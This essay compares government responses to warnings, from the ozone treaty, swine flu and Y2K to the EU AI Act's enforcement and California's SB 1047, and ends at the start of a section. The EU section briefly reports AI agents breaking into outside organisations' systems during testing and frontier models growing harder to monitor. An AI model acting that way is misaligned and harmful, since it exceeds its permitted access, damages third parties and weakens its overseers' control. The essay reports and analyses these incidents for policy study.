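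### Did governments need a disaster?

The dates only partly support the usual account, in which the ozone hole shocked the world into action. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for example, describes governments as "spurred on" by its discovery. But the US spray ban came seven years before the research team published the discovery, and the Vienna conference had planned the 1987 talks two months before publication.

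The negotiators also had trouble using the hole as evidence. Benedick told the Senate that during the talks most scientists had considered it an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Moore's memo, the economists' talking points and the options memo that Reagan initialled do not mention Antarctica, and their case depends on forecasts.

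The ozone hole probably made the danger more believable to companies, legislators and the public, even if officials could justify the treaty without it. Governments had failed to agree on controls in the 11 years before the hole became known, and American industry dropped its opposition 16 months afterwards.

The ozone hole's effect on policy is much clearer after Montreal. Within about two weeks of the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, had caused the hole. It also found small losses over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage. In London in 1990, governments replaced the treaty's 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

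A theory was therefore enough to get rid of CFC spray cans, and the addition of an unexplained ozone hole led to a moderate treaty. Governments agreed to give up CFCs entirely only once they had proof of damage. They got a second chance partly through luck. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect on ozone before it crossed a threshold and the ozone collapsed. This happened over a nearly uninhabited continent, and the phase-out could still reverse it.

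Benedick also thinks restraint helped. He insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science. Climate campaigners, he says, predicted catastrophe after the hot summer of 1988 and lost the public's attention when milder summers followed. He is praising his own conduct, but the economists' remark about crying wolf suggests he was right that opponents would seize on any exaggeration.

### What made the treaty work

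Few parties had to agree, because five companies made CFCs in bulk in the United States, and the United States, Japan and the European Community together accounted for about 90% of world production and consumption. In September 1987 the US government nearly lost this advantage. A Los Angeles Times (1987) editorial criticised the government's last-minute demand for an approval rule that would have let any producing country block the treaty. The final version needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of consumption, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

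Industry was in a position to develop substitutes for CFCs. In June 1986 manufacturers said that safe alternatives might be possible if the price was high enough. Shultz argued that US industry could manage the 20% cut with existing products and would have 8 to 12 years to invent what it needed for the next 30%. Once the treaty guaranteed a shrinking market for CFCs, companies competed to replace them. AT&T, for instance, began cleaning circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit. Benedick says the costs turned out much lower than predicted.

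The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) sets out the incentives for joining. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and from 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay each cut by ten years.

The treaty also required expert reviews at least every four years, starting in 1990. After a review, a two-thirds majority of members representing at least half of consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the decision bound all members, including those that had voted against it. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which countries had to ratify. The London meeting used both methods on the same day. The tighter limits took effect in just over eight months,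 but the amendment, which added chemicals and a fund for developing countries, took more than two years.

The EPA has since estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The ozone layer should recover within decades. The 13-year delay between warning and treaty still did harm, because much of what factories released in that time will stay in the atmosphere for decades.

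### How AI compares

Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers. But while a government could end the supply of CFCs by closing factories, shutting down an AI developer would not withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

AI has no safer substitute like the citrus solvent. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, but no safer product does everything a frontier model does, so strict limits would mean giving up some of the benefits. Regulators also lack a good unit of measurement. The Montreal negotiators could multiply kilograms of each chemical by its estimated power to destroy ozone. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, which is much less reliable. Some AI safety advocates would rather base legal limits on tests of dangerous abilities, but they admit such tests are hard to keep up to date.

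The same advocates would copy the trade measures by restricting market access for countries that stay out of an AI treaty. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) draws a similar lesson for cyber threats and credits the ozone treaty's mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties. Trade measures are easier to enforce on chemicals at a port than on software used over the internet.

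The review mechanism is probably the most useful part to borrow, because it let governments sign a modest agreement early and strengthen it without starting again. For AI, it would have to run much faster. Reviews every four years suited a gas that accumulates over decades. Even the eight months that the London limits took to come into force would be a long time for AI.

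## Swine flu in 1976 and the Year 2000 bug: action without a disaster

When President Gerald Ford decided in March 1976 to vaccinate the whole US population against swine flu, his officials planned no regular review of the science like the one the Montreal Protocol later required at least every four years. No pandemic came, and the vaccine seems to have given a few hundred people a paralysing illness. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might fail on 1 January 2000, and again no disaster followed. The swine flu warning was a false alarm, but the computer warning is harder to judge because the repairs may explain why so little went wrong.

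### An outbreak at one army camp

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, began catching respiratory infections, and one died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in him and three others. The virus resembled the presumed cause of the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, so it could evidently pass from person to person.

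But by early March doctors had confirmed only 13 cases, one of them fatal, and searches elsewhere in the United States and abroad had found no other spread between people, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, had asked Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a physician, both at Harvard, to study the decision.

The CDC had little time to wait for more evidence. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that if manufacturers slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. David Sencer directed the CDC in 1976, and Donald Millar helped run the programme.

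On 10 March the CDC's outside vaccine advisers agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20%, but they did not state or debate these figures at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine rather than inject it, but nobody answered him.

Sencer and his staff had already discussed storing the vaccine, and he had rejected the idea. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, while the virus made people ill within days. Air travellers could also carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. A colleague also pointed out how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

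### From 2% to certainty in five days

In a memo of 13 March, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asked for a single "go or no go" decision on whether to make the vaccine and give it to everyone. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable a pandemic was, and an official replied, "Unknown." That morning Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

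The advisers had thought mainly about whether the virus would spread, and few expected it to be very severe. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 to 20%, and the chance that such a pandemic would be as deadly as the one in 1918 was also 2 to 20%, the chance of another 1918 was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25.

Officials usually have more to fear from a false alarm than from missing a real threat, but Sencer's memo reversed this because it was on paper and could leak. One of Ford's aides called it "a gun to our head". Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the odds were only 2 or 5%.

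Ford did look for dissent. On 24 March he gathered scientists at the White House, asked for a show of hands and then for objections, and offered to hear doubts in private. Nobody objected, although one expert later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Several thought Ford had already decided. Alexander was not there, because the aide who drew up the list did not know him and nobody else proposed him. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, six weeks after the CDC had identified the virus. He later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

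### Ten weeks of vaccination

The first injections came six months after the announcement. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers would not release vaccine without cover. Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. The CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but the scare had created enough support to pass a bill that made the federal government the defendant in any claim. Ford signed it on 12 August.

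Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after receiving injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. The CDC pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have explained this beforehand. The officials had discussed such deaths but feared that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

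In late November, doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, in people who had been vaccinated. The CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found that the risk seemed higher after vaccination. Officials could not describe the risk on the consent form until they knew how large it was. They therefore stopped the programme on 16 December, and it never resumed on a large scale.

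By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Later estimates put their risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, 11 times the usual risk, and their risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. That implies a little under 400 cases and about 20 deaths. In the whole period, doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

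### What the official study found

Neustadt and Fineberg think Ford wanted to protect public health, and they criticise how his advisers framed the choice. They do not blame party politics, though many people did at the time.

Their first complaint is that nobody stated a probability. Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to give the president a number, because they considered subjective estimates unscientific. Even a low number might have justified the programme. At the death rate from Guillain-Barré syndrome, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. With a 2% chance of a pandemic, vaccination would still have saved lives on average if it prevented more than about 5,300 deaths in that pandemic. But a number would have helped officials change their minds. By late July the world had gone six months without a new case, and officials could have asked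 an adviser who had said 10% in March for a new figure, whereas they could not revise "possible, probability unknown" in the same way.

The study also criticizes Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to people. Only manufacturing depended on the eggs, but he put both decisions under the same two-week deadline. That left almost no time to examine mass vaccination, which carried most of the risk.

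Finally, the government did not set a point at which it would reconsider the programme. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, recommended formal reviews for decisions based on little data. Sencer replied that officials had in effect reviewed the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that a review needs a list of the original assumptions to check, and that officials should answer Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan, and how, before they start.

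Sencer and Millar still believe it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. They note that after an early outbreak at an army base in April 1918, flu did not become widespread until late summer, so a quiet spring proved little. This is a good defence of making the vaccine in March, but a much weaker defence of injecting it in October, after six more months without an outbreak.

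### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. They expected owners to replace the software long before 2000, but much of it stayed in use. GAO explained to Congress in 1998 that such programs could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 99 and get 64, but a year later it would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35.

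Engineers could expand every year to four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program reads low two-digit numbers as years in the 2000s and high ones as years in the 1900s. Either repair was simple, but it was hard to find every date in millions of lines of old, often undocumented code and then check that the repaired system still worked with other organizations' systems.

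Predictions ranged widely. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the problem, said he did not know whether it would be a "bump in the road" or cause a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). His committee called the fault a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in early 1999. The committee also dismissed talk of the death of civilisation as greatly exaggerated, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999).

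By then, the US government had been working on the problem for years. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge of federal repairs. Clinton later appointed John Koskinen, whose council set up more than 20 working groups with industry. Congress passed two laws to reduce companies' fear of lawsuits, which had held up the swine flu vaccine. Estimated federal costs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in mid-1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999).

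Britain also started early, and some analysts thought it spent about as much per head as the United States. Many other governments began late. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on the subject in December 1998, and Koskinen guessed that half of them were not sure why they were there.

The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), puts total US spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. It cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives a figure approaching £400 billion. There was no agreed way to count the spending, and the totals overstate the cost of the precaution because some of the money bought new computers that organisations would have bought eventually.

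### A quiet New Year

Hundreds of systems did fail, and engineers fixed most of them quickly. A ground station for US spy satellites broke down, some shops charged customers' credit cards twice, and about 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Payments of $50 million from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, arrived a day late. Prison door systems failed in British Columbia, a Japanese hospital device miscalculated patients' ages, and a Korean university dated its graduation certificates 1900. The Senate committee collected these reports but could not verify each one or confirm that the date fault caused the failures.

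This outcome could mean either that the danger was small or that people removed it in time, a case of the preparedness paradox.

When precautions have been taken, the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the danger was not real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is, the precautions have a 90% chance of preventing a disaster. When no disaster comes, the official should lower the 50% only to about 47%. If nobody had taken precautions, and a real danger had a 90% chance of causing a disaster, the same outcome should lower it to about 9%.

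The paradox does not apply to the swine flu warning, because the virus had vanished before anyone received the vaccine, and only about a fifth of the population ever did. It could apply to the Year 2000 bug, so the best evidence on that warning comes from places that took few precautions.

### Countries that did little

Countries that started late on the Year 2000 bug came through well. Experts had expected serious trouble in Japan, China, Italy and Venezuela, among others, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bugs' bite wasn't worse*. "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," said Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley in an international banking group on the problem. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* adds Russia and small African nations to the list, and asks whether the Year 2000 scare was a con.

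In defence of the spending, the CFO argues that poorer countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This is more convincing for Russia than for Japan. The Senate committee adds that late starters could use software tools and lessons that early starters had paid for, and that they did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Many set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. These points help explain why waiting worked for some countries, and they suggest it would have worked less well if everyone had waited.

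Bennett also said that there were more failures abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. He was probably right. Britain was one of 32 countries that reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, although news services had reported some there. But the disasters people had feared would have been too big for a government to keep quiet.

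The Australian economist John Quiggin, the most prominent academic critic, concludes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. He thinks organisations should have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and dealt with other faults as they appeared, an approach called "fix on failure". Australia's Treasury was fairly calm at the time. It noted that firms knew the exact date and could plan around it, and that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence (The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*).

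The best evidence in Quiggin's *Y2K* is that 1999 passed without a serious incident, even for schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little to prepare. Software often handles future dates, so many faults should have shown up early, and the consultancy Gartner suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000.

The forecasts about embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery such as pumps and power equipment, were also far too high. Much of the fear that power and water would fail depended on these chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs cannot explain the difference, because the tests measured how often the chips themselves were faulty.

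The warning therefore seems to have been partly right. Large, old systems that handled payments and records did contain the fault, and their owners had good reason to repair them before the deadline. The warning of a general breakdown was mostly a false alarm. The Senate committee defends the spending by the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, which is a fair way to judge a decision, but it does not answer Quiggin's point that officials learned a good deal during 1999 and hardly changed course. Some politicians cite the bug as a failed prediction when they dismiss warnings about AI, but that description fits only the predicted general breakdown.

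### Deciding in stages

Officials cannot know in advance which alarms will prove false, but they can often limit the harm from acting on a false one. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have made the swine flu vaccine at once and begun injections only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. This plan would have resembled the standby power that Congress gave the EPA a year later to protect the ozone layer.

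Staging would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the estimated $134 million cost. But with no second outbreak, the vaccine would have stayed in storage, which would have avoided the cases of paralysis and much of the damage to the CDC's reputation.

The drawback of waiting for a trigger is the time it takes to vaccinate people afterwards. Sceptical state officials said they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. If cases doubled every four days, two months would allow 15 doublings, a roughly 33,000-fold increase. Sencer was right to worry about this delay, though his programme needed more than ten weeks to reach a fifth of the population. A trigger would have worked only if officials had used the summer to settle the insurance dispute, deliver the vaccine and train staff, so that only the injections remained.

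The Year 2000 bug had a fixed deadline, so computer owners could not wait for a first disaster, but they could have tested their systems before repairing them. If engineers had sampled embedded chips in 1997 rather than in the last months of 1999, they could have concentrated on payment systems and left most machinery alone. Acting in stages helps most when an early, cheap step provides evidence about whether an expensive one is necessary.

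It also protects an agency's ability to give the next warning. Califano replaced Sencer in February 1977. A year later the health department asked Congress to fund a modest $15 million programme to vaccinate the elderly and chronically ill against ordinary flu. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that the request came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

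## The European Union's AI Act: five years from proposal to enforcement

President Ford announced mass vaccination six weeks after scientists identified the swine flu virus. The European Union was far slower with its AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021 but could not enforce it against the makers of general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026. In the weeks before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave the Commission an almost immediate test of its new powers. By early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers to its questions.

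### Three institutions and one text

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must then approve identical wording. Council approval normally takes at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Parliament and the Council each work out a position, which in Parliament means getting a text through committees. Their negotiators then merge the two versions in private, and both institutions vote on the result. A concession that wins over one group can lose another, so the bargaining is slow even when nearly everyone wants a law.

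The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. It proposed to ban a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as predicting for the police whether someone will reoffend, and place few requirements on the rest. ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later, did not fit these categories. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service.

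The chapter was in doubt until the last weeks. Companies lobbied to keep their largest models out of the law, as Verfassungsblog noted at the time, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

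Those negotiations took up only half of the five years. The agreement then went through formal votes, legal checks and translation, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legislators had also built in time for companies and regulators to prepare. Experts used that time to write a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not.

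The last year of waiting is harder to defend. Developers had legal duties from August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces those duties, could only contact companies informally. It could not demand access to a model until August 2026. According to The Next Web, the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June 2026.

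### Eleven doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

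Just over 63 months passed between the Act's proposal and its enforcement. At the slower pace, time horizons would have doubled 9 times, and at the faster pace nearly 18 times. A better estimate applies the slower pace up to March 2025 and the faster one afterwards:

47 ÷ 7 + 16.4 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 + 4.6 ≈ 11.3 doublings

That is about a 2,500-fold increase. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so this implies that the horizon grew from roughly half a minute when the Commission proposed the law to roughly a day when enforcement began. The true number of doublings may be higher, because METR already saw signs of a faster pace in 2024.

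| Step | Date | Time since previous step | Estimated doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | | |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 2 years 7 months | 4.5 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 8 months | 1.1 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | 12 months | 2.3 |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 months | 3.3 |

About 60% of the doublings came after the political agreement. When the negotiators settled on long preparation periods in 2023, the trend at the time implied fewer than two doublings a year, but there were more than three in the final year.

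This does not mean that AI became 2,500 times more dangerous, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and much of the growth was from models that could do almost nothing alone to models that could do a little. The parts of the law tied to the technology of the day, such as the 2021 list of purposes and the computing threshold, aged badly. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks aged better because it applies to whatever a model can do, whether its time horizon is a minute or a week.

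The Commission can adjust that threshold more quickly through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. At the latest pace, even three months is most of the time a doubling takes.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The rules on general-purpose models went ahead on schedule, but the older rules on high-risk systems did not. These were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

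One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The law presumes that a company following such standards complies. The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August. The law firm CMS points out that member states had also been slow to set up national authorities.

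Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council agreed on 29 June. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and rules for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, explains the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. The amendments also tightened parts of the Act by banning apps that make fake nude images of people and widening the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

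The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to apply as soon as the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around these, but the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one.

Critics attack the delay from opposite sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus did not fix this, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the *New York Times* interviewed more than 20 people about governments and AI and described the law as a onetime blueprint that has become a cautionary tale, partly because fears about competitiveness slowed it down. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute,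 which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

Without the missing standards, it would have been unfair to fine firms under duties that nobody had spelled out. But the delay means that the people these systems judge, such as suspects and job applicants, must wait longer for protection. The Commission might have reduced that harm with an interim code. Experts wrote the code for general-purpose models in about ten months. An interim code would have given firms guidance to follow, though not the legal presumption of compliance that a standard provides.

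The omnibus also shows how fast the EU can legislate when it is in a hurry. Everyone involved knew that the first of the old rules would apply in August if they did not finish. They still had to wait for opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory bodies. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists these opinions along with the work of five parliamentary committees. Talks expected to end in April ran over because of a disagreement about product rules, according to Mondaq. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that the amendments took effect on 27 July. That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the deadline. Time horizons would have doubled more than twice in that period. The amendments were also meant to make life easier for companies, which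 would have had more reason to resist new duties.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office usually begins by asking a company for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself and demand the access it needs. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a danger. If the office finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

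The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined without causing harm. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough.

Restricting sales is the most powerful of these measures, but it suits some dangers better than others. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can say it has fixed the fault or switched to a different model. He thinks regulators should ask which powers could stop the next incident, and suggests cutting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems. If a company uses a model only internally, barring the model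 from the European market would not stop the company from testing it in California.

The AI Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### The first investigations

By mid-September 2026 the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. It asked how they secure their models and monitor them after release, and whether they let outsiders test them. OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) describes these events in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported them on 14 October.

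The Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

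The companies may have a strong defence. The Act as passed in 2024 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office cannot act against the companies. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market. He thinks applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions on which there is no consensus.

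The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has already treated a testing accident in May as covered by the Act, acknowledging that OpenAI had failed to file the required report.

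The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much, because neither company meant to test its agents on real organisations. The Commission has the better argument about the law's purpose, though not about its wording, because the lawyers' reading would exempt unreleased models, which are often a developer's most capable. A court may still apply the exemption as written. If the Commission imposes a fine and the company challenges it, a ruling could take years. The timing may also matter, since the companies disclosed these break-ins before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

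Pandit suggests an approach that relies less on the exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office could check whether they did so for the models they sell in Europe.

### What the slow years bought

Supporters of the Act can point out that its powers already existed when the incidents happened. After Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. That was an exaggeration, given the dispute over testing, but having no Act would have been much worse. If the Commission had started from nothing in August 2026 and moved as fast as it did with the omnibus, it would have had a law by spring 2027 at the earliest, and companies would then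 have needed time to comply.

This timing was partly luck, because the enforcement date was unrelated to the incidents. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, a year earlier, the AI Office could not have compelled OpenAI to answer any questions.

The long negotiations also gave the law legitimacy. In her 2023 article for Verfassungsblog, Emborg proposed letting the Commission change more of the rules through delegated acts, which would be faster. She conceded that the Commission could then make decisions without the active approval of Parliament and the Council, though either could object or revoke the power. Approval matters more when enforcement is likely to be expensive. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, and President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in reply. Member states are probably more willing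 to bear such costs for a law they negotiated than for an order the Commission improvised.

The Act also gives companies some certainty. "Right now, at least the EU AI Act gives us a standard," Amy Worley of the consultancy Berkeley Research Group told Axios. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) adds that Anthropic will put a hidden watermark in text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. The law changed what a leading developer does before the Commission had fined anyone under it. Whether it has made developers more careful with dangerous models is less clear, since the summer's break-ins happened about a year after the duty to reduce systemic risks took effect.

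These arguments are a better defence of the five years of law-making than of the months since. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, says the Commission's working methods do not suit a technology that changes this fast, and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The scientists who are supposed to alert the AI Office to dangers first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report about themselves.

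Some of the caution is reasonable, because a badly prepared first case could lose in court and leave the AI Office weaker than before. But four months passed between the start of enforcement and the reports of formal investigations. That is longer than METR's latest doubling time, and the Commission did not need a vote to move faster. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. He wants the Commission to give the office the political backing, money and technical experts to use those powers immediately.

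## California's frontier AI bills: a veto in 2024 and a law in 2025

California had a law on catastrophic AI risk in force less than two years after State Senator Scott Wiener introduced his first bill on the subject in February 2024. The EU took more than five years to do the same. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they deal with such risks.

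### A duty to prevent catastrophe

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold by regulation. Apart from adjustments for inflation, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

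The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or at least $500 million of damage from such a cyberattack. The definition also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

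The 2024 bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that set out tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Firms that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have to identify their customers.

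"Reasonable care" is the usual standard in American negligence law. A developer would not have been liable just because its model did harm. A court would have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether staff followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. An earlier, stricter draft included a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer making one had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that under the later wording nobody had to prove anything or prevent every harm.

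The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model above the cost threshold, those maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could seek an injunction even if no harm had occurred.

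### The fight over SB 1047

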